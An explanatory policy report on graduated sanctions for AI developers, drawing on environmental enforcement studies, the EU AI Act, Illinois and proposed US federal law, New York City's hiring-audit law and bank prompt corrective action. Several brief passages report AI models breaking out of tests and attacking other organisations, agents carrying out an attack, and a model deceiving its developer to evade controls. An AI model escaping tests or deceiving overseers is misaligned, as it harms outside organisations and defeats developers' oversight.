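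### Closer inspection after a violation

In 1988, Winston Harrington tried to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are low. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group. A violation moves a firm into the strict group, and a clean inspection there gives it a chance to return to the lenient group.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory. The chance of inspection was 20% in the lenient group and 50% in the strict group, and the fines were 50 and 300 experimental dollars. In some rounds, a participant who passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient one.

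Suppose complying costs 200 and the expected fine in the strict group is 150. By Becker's condition, a firm in that group should violate. But complying also gives the firm a 45% chance of leaving the group, which is worth about 112 with these numbers. That reduces the net cost of complying to about 88, less than the expected fine, so the firm complies. Economists call this effect leverage because the regulator gets more compliance from the same fine.

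The firm still violates in the lenient group, where a violation costs it only about 60 on average, even counting the risk of a transfer. It spends 69% of its time there in the long run, so the scheme raises its compliance from zero to 31%. The model assumes that firms plan ahead, that inspections are always accurate, and that the regulator can't raise the fine. Under these assumptions, firms with low compliance costs always comply, those with high costs never do, and those in between comply only under close inspection.

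In the experiment, 114 students at Purdue University each made 61 choices for real money. The table shows how often students in the strict group committed violations.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after a clean inspection | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
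| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

A better chance of release reduced violations at every cost, but far less sharply than the model predicts. At a cost of 200, violations fell from 49% to 37%, while the model predicts a fall from 100% to zero. At 375, the model predicts no difference, but violations fell from 81% to 64%. Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes are expensive. Companies with lawyers and accountants might behave more like the model, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

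The return condition matters a great deal in these models. Cason and Gangadharan mention a 1984 model by Greenberg with a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. In theory, this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes find violations where there are none, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. AI audits will produce some false alarms, so a firm at any step of a sanction ladder needs a way to move back down.

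*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposes moving firms into the strict group at random and releasing them only after they pass an inspection. This requires fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme, but the random assignment would be hard to justify to a developer that had done nothing wrong.

### Evidence from polluting plants

The best field evidence for escalation comes from enforcement of the US Clean Air Act. Blundell and colleagues analysed more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. The EPA classes the worst offenders as "high priority violators", which face more inspections and higher fines than ordinary violators, as well as deadlines for repairs. A plant leaves that status only after resolving all its outstanding violations.

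One Texas oil refinery had committed only minor violations until 2011, when a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another, minor release in 2012, the fine was double what it would have been without that status. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after making two investments to reduce and monitor pollution.

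The researchers used plants' investment decisions to estimate how costly fines, inspections and high-priority status were to the plants. They then simulated a regulator that ignored each plant's history. With the same total fines, pollution damage was 164% higher. Keeping damage at its actual level required 519% more in fines, or about six times as much. These estimates come from a model of how plants make decisions, not from an experiment in which some plants faced escalation and others didn't.

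Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the Clean Water Act. They found that a little extra punishment prevents ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators than at frequent ones. Frequent violators respond more strongly to the threat of a penalty, but maintaining that threat costs much more. A regulator that promises to fine every violation has to bring ten cases a year against a plant that violates ten times, but only one against a plant that violates once.

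The two studies can both be right, because Blundell and colleagues compare the existing escalation with none at all, while Shimshack and Ward ask where to spend the next dollar in a system that already punishes frequent violators far more severely. Together they suggest that sanctions should escalate, but that regulators may make the lower ones too weak. Shimshack and Ward add that warning letters may do little to change how large industrial plants behave. They don't claim that their results will hold for other kinds of regulation.

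Other studies have found smaller effects. Cason and Gangadharan cite research on Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly. In 2009, Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested responsive regulation on Australian businesses that had dealt with the country's competition regulator. They found little evidence that the regulator was more lenient with businesses that cooperated and tougher on those that resisted. Where it was, the effect on compliance was small. A more conciliatory style improved businesses' attitudes, but they found no evidence that it improved compliance.

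### A simulated AI regulator

There is no comparable field evidence for AI yet, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) simulated a regulator with graduated sanctions. The simulation covered six fictional AI developers over 40 months, along with their customers, funders and the press. Each month the regulator could request a voluntary commitment, publish an advisory, require safety disclosures, order an audit, impose a sanction or open an emergency investigation. In most runs of interest, language models played the developers, funders and regulator.

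The simulation doesn't show whether any of these steps works. The researchers designed it mainly to study whether test questions should be secret, and they assumed the effects of the sanctions. For example, a sanctioned developer automatically became 25% less likely to have an incident each month. When they removed the regulator, the effects on market concentration were small or changed direction between runs, so they drew no conclusion.

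The simulation also doesn't test whether the threat of harsher sanctions changes developers' behavior, which is the main way a ladder is supposed to work. The language models playing developers received no information about the regulator's interventions and could detect only the consequences, such as slower research, so they couldn't respond to the threat. A useful follow-up would tell the developers the rules and compare a ladder with a flat penalty that is equally severe on average.

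### The cheap first violation

If the first step is only a warning, a company may assume it can break the rules once without penalty. Suppose it saves $20 million a year by leaving out the employee checks and has a 25% chance of being caught each year. On average, it will have saved $80 million by the time it is warned. The students in Cason and Gangadharan's lenient group behaved similarly, committing violations between 73% and 93% of the time when violating was profitable.

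Becker's condition applies to all the consequences of detection, including closer audits, lost customers and a higher fine next time. To deter a violation with a one-off gain of $20 million, these consequences must together cost the company more than $80 million. Few warnings will have consequences that large, so warnings are best kept for honest mistakes and violations that bring little profit. The result from the Clean Water Act also supports starting with a firmer sanction.

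Regulators can make the first violation less profitable by auditing past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment on tax audits, in which some participants who were caught had their future years audited and others had their past years audited. Auditing only future years produced less compliance, because people could cheat until they were caught and then behave well for a while. An AI auditor can check past conduct by reading old logs, whereas a pollution inspector usually can't measure last year's smoke. If the regulator can recover everything a company has saved since the violation began, the company gains very little by waiting for a warning. This requires the company to have kept its logs, so deleting them should carry a heavy penalty of its own.

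A mild first step also encourages companies to report their own violations. If the penalty is $80 million and the chance of detection is 25%, hiding a violation costs a company $20 million on average, so it will report the violation only if the penalty for doing so is lower than that. This is a strong reason to keep a mild first step for companies that report themselves, even if those that get caught start at a higher one.

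### When to skip steps

Graduated sanctions can also be too slow. If a regulator moves up one step after each yearly audit, from a warning to an order, a fine and then a restriction, a persistent violator will keep running its system without restrictions until the fourth audit. By comparison, the agents in the Hugging Face attack needed less than a week to carry it out. A fine also can't undo a catastrophe, and it won't deter one properly if the damage would be far greater than what the company could pay.

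Defenders of stepped sanctions usually reply that serious cases should start at a higher step. The EPA already moves a plant straight into high-priority status for certain violations, such as failing to get a required permit for a major source of pollution. Braithwaite has likewise described starting at the bottom of the pyramid of sanctions as a presumption that grave danger can override.

Skipping steps makes sense when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, when the company hid the violation, or when it has ignored an earlier order. If the payments agent sends five invoices to the wrong department, an order to fix the agent is enough. If it starts emptying a client's account and staff delete the logs, the regulator should restrict it the same day. The regulator should publish these conditions in advance and keep them narrow, because marginal deterrence disappears again if almost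 every violation draws the harshest sanction.

Separating protection from punishment also helps. A regulator can restrict a dangerous agent immediately, then take six months to work out who was at fault and what the fine should be. The restriction is justified even if nobody did anything wrong, and the regulator can lift it quickly if the alarm was false. A large fine requires more evidence and is harder to reverse.

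### A top step that nobody uses

Companies discount threats they don't believe. If a company thinks there is only a 20% chance that the regulator will impose an $80 million penalty after detecting a violation, the expected penalty after detection is $16 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to $4 million, far below the $20 million gain. This doubt also weakens the lower steps, because a company has little reason to obey an order if it expects nothing worse to follow.

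A regulator may never use its top step because the threat works perfectly or because it is unwilling to carry the threat out, and outsiders can't tell which. Using the step occasionally shows that the regulator is willing. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one water polluter greatly strengthened the regulator's credibility with all the other plants. The effect may not last, however. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, note that offending often falls only temporarily after a publicised success by law enforcement. Their explanation depends on the cost of starting enforcement, such as hiring specialists, which gives offenders reason to think that a regulator that has just acted is still active.

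The top step should therefore be one that officials are willing to use. They may hesitate to shut down a large AI developer, just as they may hesitate to revoke a major IVO's licence, but they can easily require an employee to approve every payment for two months. Bank regulators also tie some restrictions to measured results, which gives officials less discretion over whether to act.

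## Warnings, corrective orders and fines in AI law

AI laws already include most of the milder sanctions, but hardly any single law has them all. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, with measures ranging from informal talks to fines of billions of euros. Illinois can impose only civil penalties on developers that break its audit law, though the maximum rises after a first violation. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would introduce daily fines and emergency orders but very little between them.

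### The EU's sequence of powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office now does most of that work. The Act's first substantive amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027. For those inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The amendment did not change the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

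The amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The office now supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. If OpenAI sold the payments agent from the earlier examples, the AI Office would supervise it. If a small software firm built the same agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority would normally supervise it.

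With a general-purpose model, officials have five main responses, which they would normally use in this order:

1. They talk to the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice".
2. They request information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.
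3. They evaluate the model. They can do this if the information was insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm.
4. They require measures. The provider may have to meet a duty it has neglected or reduce a particular risk, and in extreme cases withdraw the model.
5. The Commission imposes a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

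*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares part of the fourth step to EU competition law. While officials are considering measures, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding in return for taking no further action. These commitments are effectively corrective actions drafted by the company that has to carry them out. For example, a provider whose model helps too readily with cyberattacks might commit to screening accounts and having an outsider re-test the model every month.

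The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. Officials can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what they are examining, whereas METR and Apollo have no such power at the companies that host them.

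The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo's contract with OpenAI would therefore count against Apollo, but wouldn't automatically rule it out. A strict ban on such ties might have left the Commission with very few experts to appoint. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one who loses their independence or fails to protect secrets.

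Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Act sets no standard period for fixing the fault itself. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if it continued, from the day it stopped. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. If a provider skipped a required risk assessment on 1 March 2027 and the Commission asked about it on 1 March 2030, the Commission could fine the provider until March 2035. Further steps could extend that to March 2037, or later if the case has been before the EU's court.

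The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if its information was misleading, or if the model's risks change significantly. This makes it safer for officials to accept a promise. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, so officials don't have to start with the mildest step.

Sources disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring an information request. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3% or €15 million. Mondaq seems to be right, because the Act's article on fines for model providers has a single maximum, and the 1% figure comes from a separate rule on misleading information about AI systems. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the refusal is an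 offence in itself. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for withholding information without first proving that its model is unsafe.

The Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for banned practices. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since 2 December the bans have covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

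### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information", in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and saw the process from their side, so the earlier date is probably more reliable. For some AI systems, a company may lawfully ignore a "simple" request, but providers of general-purpose models must answer.

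TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered independent external evaluations, among other things, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how companies should have these done. A request for information can work as a mild warning because it shows a company what officials expect before anyone accuses it of anything.

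The Commission may soon take harsher steps against OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, it asked both companies about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both, possibly in December 2026 but perhaps not until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

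These cases would test how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work, because it exempts some research and the attacks happened during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say it doesn't cover the research, testing or development phase. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses the dispute over the Act's scope, its fines will do little about the kind of incident that worried people most in 2026.

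The AI Office also has limited staff and political support. It employs about 125 people, which Benifei thinks is nowhere near enough. Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the part of the office supervising general-purpose models should grow to at least 160 people by 2030. An EU official told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. Companies will take the fines less seriously if they believe this. But four months is too short to conclude that the office is timid, particularly since the Act encourages it to start gently.

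### Fines in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act

The Illinois Act has far fewer levels of sanction. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, by suing the developer. Latham & Watkins give the maximum civil penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the amount depending on severity. New York's frontier AI law has the same maximums, while California's has a maximum of $1 million, even for repeat violations. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, but none of the three state laws gives officials that power.

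Violations of the Illinois Act vary in seriousness. A developer breaks the law if it publishes its audit summary late or fails to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. One example of such an incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could send a warning letter before suing, but the Act doesn't appear to require one or to give the developer a set time to fix the violation.

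The maximum penalty for a first violation looks low even compared with the cost of an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more. Suppose a good audit would cost a developer $2 million in 2028, and the developer doesn't hire an auditor. People would notice, because the Act requires the developer to publish the audit report, but the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the developer would save at least $1 million by breaking the law. If it skipped the audit again in 2029, the maximum would be $3 million, which is more than the audit would cost, although the judge could set a lower penalty. Bad publicity would probably deter most companies in the first year anyway.

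The July version of the FRONTIER Act is far stricter about delay. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, and the federal attorney general and any state attorneys general who opt in could enforce it. A developer that went 200 days without a required audit could owe $200 million. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

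Under daily fines, a company that has already broken the law can still save money by repairing the fault. Daily fines also make small faults expensive. A developer that forgets to post a summary on its website for 60 days faces a maximum fine of $60 million, the same as one that ignores its own safety framework for 60 days, though courts would presumably treat the two very differently.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act bill, July version |
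|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Neglecting a provider's duties; refusing information, access or a required measure | Violating the Act, for example by having no audit or not following the framework | Failing to publish, report, have an audit or follow the framework |
| Who decides | European Commission | A court, after the state attorney general sues | Federal or participating state attorneys general enforce |
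| First response | Usually talks, then a request for information | A civil penalty; no earlier step required | A civil penalty; no earlier step required |
| Time to cure | No standard period; at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | None set | None set for ordinary fines; usually a chance to cure before a provisional emergency order |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order |
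| Repeat violations | No fixed increase; gravity and duration affect the fine | Up to $3 million each | No higher rate, but fines build up daily |

### Is a bad audit result punishable?

Under these laws, a bad audit result can be evidence of an offence, depending on what the auditor found, but it is generally not an offence in itself.

For example, a developer whose framework promises 40 safety tests for every new model violates both the Illinois Act and the federal bill if it hires no auditor. If it hires one and the auditor finds that staff skipped three of the tests, the developer can be fined under either text for not following its framework. The attorney general would still have to prove the violation, and in Illinois would have to start from a report that the developer has redacted.

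Now suppose the developer ran all 40 tests, but an outside assessor concludes that they are too easy and the model is more dangerous than the scores suggest. Illinois has no penalty for this, because the developer kept its promise. Under the federal bill, a very large developer must have an IVO assess whether its safeguards are adequate, but a bad assessment is not itself an offence. The developer could be fined if it missed the deadline for responding or its framework fell below the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write.

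The EU is the most likely of the three to penalise weak safeguards. Providers of the most advanced models must by law assess and reduce systemic risks, so an evaluation that finds poor safeguards may show that a provider has broken the law, even if it followed all its own written procedures. The Commission would still have to establish that violation, but it could fine the provider for ignoring a required fix without having to argue about the original safeguards.

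If an unfavourable audit finding automatically led to a $100 million fine, a developer would fight much harder over every draft and try much harder to find a lenient auditor. It might also stop looking for faults. It would be better to punish a company for failing to repair a serious fault by a reasonable date, which somebody must have the power to set. A company that acted on an honest finding would then lose little.

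### New York City's hiring law

Since 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish this result and go on using the tool, though a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination case.

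The fines are small. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the maximum as $1,500 per instance. The limit for a first violation is $500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could therefore owe $149,000 ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 99), which would hurt a small business but hardly matter to a large bank.

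Few employers published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tools do this, so one with an embarrassing audit could decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from an employer that hires without automated tools.

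The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the same difficulty. New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the agency had missed, while the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits. Those employers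 were therefore the least likely to be penalised.

If all 17 were real violations, the agency was catching about 6% of them. At that rate, the employer with 100 days of unlawful use would pay less than $9,000 on average. This estimate is probably too high, because the 6% comes from companies the agency reviewed, and most employers had little reason to expect a review. Finding the violations would have raised the expected payment much more than tripling the fine.

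DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and the city promised improvements. The agency has since become more forceful under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money, staff and technical expertise. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the agency contacts them. The law firm expects tougher enforcement, but it will take another review to find out whether the agency now catches more violations.

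### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. These audits cover far more than AI, including how platforms moderate content, label advertising and assess risks to the public, but they resemble those that Illinois will require. The company hires and pays the auditor, who checks whether it meets its legal duties. Cen and Alur note that a company may not keep the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years, and that fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

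The first reports appeared in late 2024. An auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty (positive, positive with comments, or negative), and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Negative overall opinions were common in the first round, but they are a poor measure of compliance, because a platform that fell short on one duty out of 40 gets the same overall opinion as one that fell short on 30. Readers have to go through the individual conclusions, which run to hundreds of pages, to see how far a platform fell short.

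After a negative opinion, the platform has one month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to give its reasons for refusing and describe any alternative measures. The opinion doesn't lead directly to a fine. Auditors and platforms can disagree about what the Act requires, because it uses words such as "timely" and "diligent" without defining them. For example, an auditor might think that a platform should answer complaints within a week, while the platform thinks a month is timely. Neither can settle the question, so the disagreement is recorded but stays unresolved unless the Commission or a court takes it up. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on the most contested duties, which the Commission was already investigating.

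In December 2025, the Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its advertisement archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The case can't have started with an audit, because the Commission opened it in December 2023 and published preliminary findings on these three points in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. Officials may have used later audits as supporting evidence, but they had already reached their main conclusions by then.

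The other early cases are similar. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, then against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others, and fined none of them in the first year. Officials had their own investigators and could demand documents, so they did not need to wait for an audit. These cases are weak evidence about the value of audits, since a platform that fixes a fault after a bad audit report will not appear in a list of fines. But they suggest that an audit regime needs a regulator able to investigate for itself. Illinois has given its attorney general no comparable technical staff or testing powers.

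The decision against X also combined a fine for past conduct with steps to correct practices that were still going on. The company had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would end the deceptive use of checkmarks, and 90 working days to submit a plan for the other two problems. If it failed to comply, the Commission could add periodic penalties.

### How the fines compare with revenue

The maximum fines differ greatly relative to a developer's revenue. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which implies a turnover above €300 billion. The table treats dollars and euros as equal for simplicity. The other revenue figures in the table are the Illinois threshold for a large developer, the federal bill's threshold for a very large developer, and a hypothetical developer's revenue of $30 billion.

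| Annual revenue | Illinois, one repeat violation | FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.6% | 6% | 73% | 3% |
| $5 billion | 0.06% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 3% |
| $30 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 3% |
| $300 billion (roughly Alphabet) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 3% |

A company of Alphabet's size earns $3 million in about five minutes, so the Illinois penalty may embarrass it but can't have much financial effect. The federal bill's daily fine is the same dollar amount regardless of company size, so it would be devastating for a small laboratory and minor for a very large one. A single violation would have to last about 25 years before Alphabet's fines under the bill reached the EU maximum.

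A percentage of turnover is a better basis for the maximum fine because it grows with the company, but it also counts revenue unrelated to AI. Most of Alphabet's turnover comes from advertising and other businesses, so a 3% fine could exceed what the company earns from the model in question, while a developer that sells only AI would pay in proportion to its AI business. The Commission can set a lower fine to allow for this, since 3% is the maximum.

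Whether a fine deters a developer depends partly on how it compares with the gain from breaking the rules. Suppose the developer with $30 billion in revenue could make an extra $200 million by releasing a model a month early, without the tests it had promised, and has a 25% chance of being caught. The expected fine is at most $750,000 in Illinois and $7.5 million under the federal bill, if the release counts as a single violation and lasts 30 days. Under the EU's maximum it is $225 million, just enough to make the early release unprofitable. But the fine would have to be close to that maximum, and regulators rarely start there. The developer would also have to consider lawsuits, lost customers and the reaction of its own staff, which might cost it more than any of these fines.

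### The missing step in the federal bill

Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", well before a catastrophe is imminent.

For example, suppose an IVO reports that a very large developer's model too often gives useful help with dangerous biology, and recommends a stronger filter. The developer replies that it will consider the filter for its next model, and the IVO signs an opinion that this isn't enough. If the developer has met every deadline for replying and reporting, it owes no fine. The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order only for an imminent risk, which the bill defines as a catastrophe that is "present or impending". The model is too risky by the bill's own standard, but it doesn't meet that definition. The department can order another assessment, but it would probably find the same fault.

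The department could partly solve the problem by issuing a regulation that sets a minimum for frameworks. If the minimum were strict enough, a developer with a weak filter might be in violation and face daily fines. But the regulation would apply to every large developer and take months to write, while the fault might be limited to one model. A state could not easily fill the gap, because the July version stops states from adding duties of this kind. Trahan's November outline would leave more room for state laws, but the Illinois Act doesn't grant a power to order repairs either.

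Officials with that power might order expensive changes that do little good, and an IVO that protects itself by making 80 recommendations would burden developers much more if all 80 were enforceable. Congress could limit the orders to serious weaknesses, give the developer a hearing, and let a second IVO review the proposed repair. The order would need a deadline, after which the daily fine would begin.

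It would be simpler to adopt the EU's system of binding commitments. The Commerce Department would then be able to reject an inadequate reply to the IVO and make an adequate one legally binding. A developer that promised a stronger filter by 1 June but hadn't installed it would owe up to $1 million a day from 2 June.

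## Automatic restrictions in banking, nuclear power and driverless cars

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would have to decide that a model was imminently dangerous before restricting it. In American banking, some limits take effect automatically when a ratio falls below a figure in the rules. Nuclear operators must shut down a reactor by a set deadline if essential equipment stays broken. California's limits on driverless cars still depend on an official's judgement, but since April 2026 the state has been able to restrict a fleet without taking it off the road.

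### How prompt corrective action works

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and repaid everything it owed. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too timidly against failing institutions. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls.

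The table gives the percentages for national banks in July 2026, from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, also in the eCFR, has the same figures for state-chartered banks in the Federal Reserve system. The first three ratios use progressively narrower definitions of capital and weight assets by risk, so a risky loan counts for more than a government bond. The leverage ratio uses total assets, without weighting them by risk.

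| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No special limits |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | Recovery plan; limits on growth, acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business |
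| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulator must do at least one more thing, such as replace directors, cap interest rates or make the bank shrink |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank must meet all four required ratios to stay in one of the top two categories. The largest banks have an additional leverage requirement. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

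A bank can fall through these categories quickly. Suppose it has $1 billion in assets and $60 million in capital, a leverage ratio of 6%. If it loses $25 million on bad loans, the ratio falls to 3.6% and the bank is undercapitalised. Losing another $10 million makes it significantly undercapitalised, and losing $8 million more takes the ratio below 2%. Losses of only 4.3% of its original assets have moved it from the top category to the bottom.

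The early restrictions apply without a decision by the bank's federal regulator, which supervises the process. According to eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), the rules treat a bank as knowing its category from the date its quarterly financial report is due, so it can't delay the restrictions by waiting for a letter. A bank has 15 days to tell the regulator about any event between reports that would lower its category. An undercapitalised bank normally has 45 days to submit a recovery plan, and the regulator has 60 days to answer.

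The U.S. Code bars the bank from increasing its average total assets from one quarter to the next until the regulator accepts the plan. The regulator must reject a plan that rests on unrealistic assumptions or would appreciably increase the bank's risk. These limits matter because the owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose and may be tempted to make risky loans in the hope of a quick recovery.

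The restrictions end when the bank's capital recovers, but any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan. The guarantee can cost the parent up to 5% of the bank's assets and lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised on average in each of four consecutive quarters. One good quarter is therefore enough to improve the bank's category but not to release its parent. An AI regulator could use the same idea to stop a developer from escaping supervision with one lucky test.

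### How it worked in the financial crisis

The scheme had its first serious test after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's investigative office, covered 569 banks that fell into one of the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund. At the end of the period, another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks, and only 30 were open and reasonably healthy. The other 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the fund.

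Another 25 banks failed without first becoming undercapitalised. If prompt corrective action limited losses, these banks should have cost the fund more relative to their size, but their median loss was about 29% of assets, compared with 28% for the others. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the scheme had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

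These results are disappointing, though they probably understate the scheme's value. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Banks that raised extra capital to stay out of the lower categories don't appear among the 569, and officials at the deposit insurer said many banks kept a cushion for this reason. Regulators also found the 90-day closure rule useful when they were under pressure to let a bank stay open, and the rule gave potential buyers time to examine the bank's books.

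The main fault was relying on capital as the measure. A bank's capital falls only after it has recognised its losses, and borrowers usually stop paying well before then. At the end of 2007, bad loans averaged 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1% at similar healthy banks. Nearly half of the undercapitalised banks that failed did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised, which left little time for a recovery plan to work.

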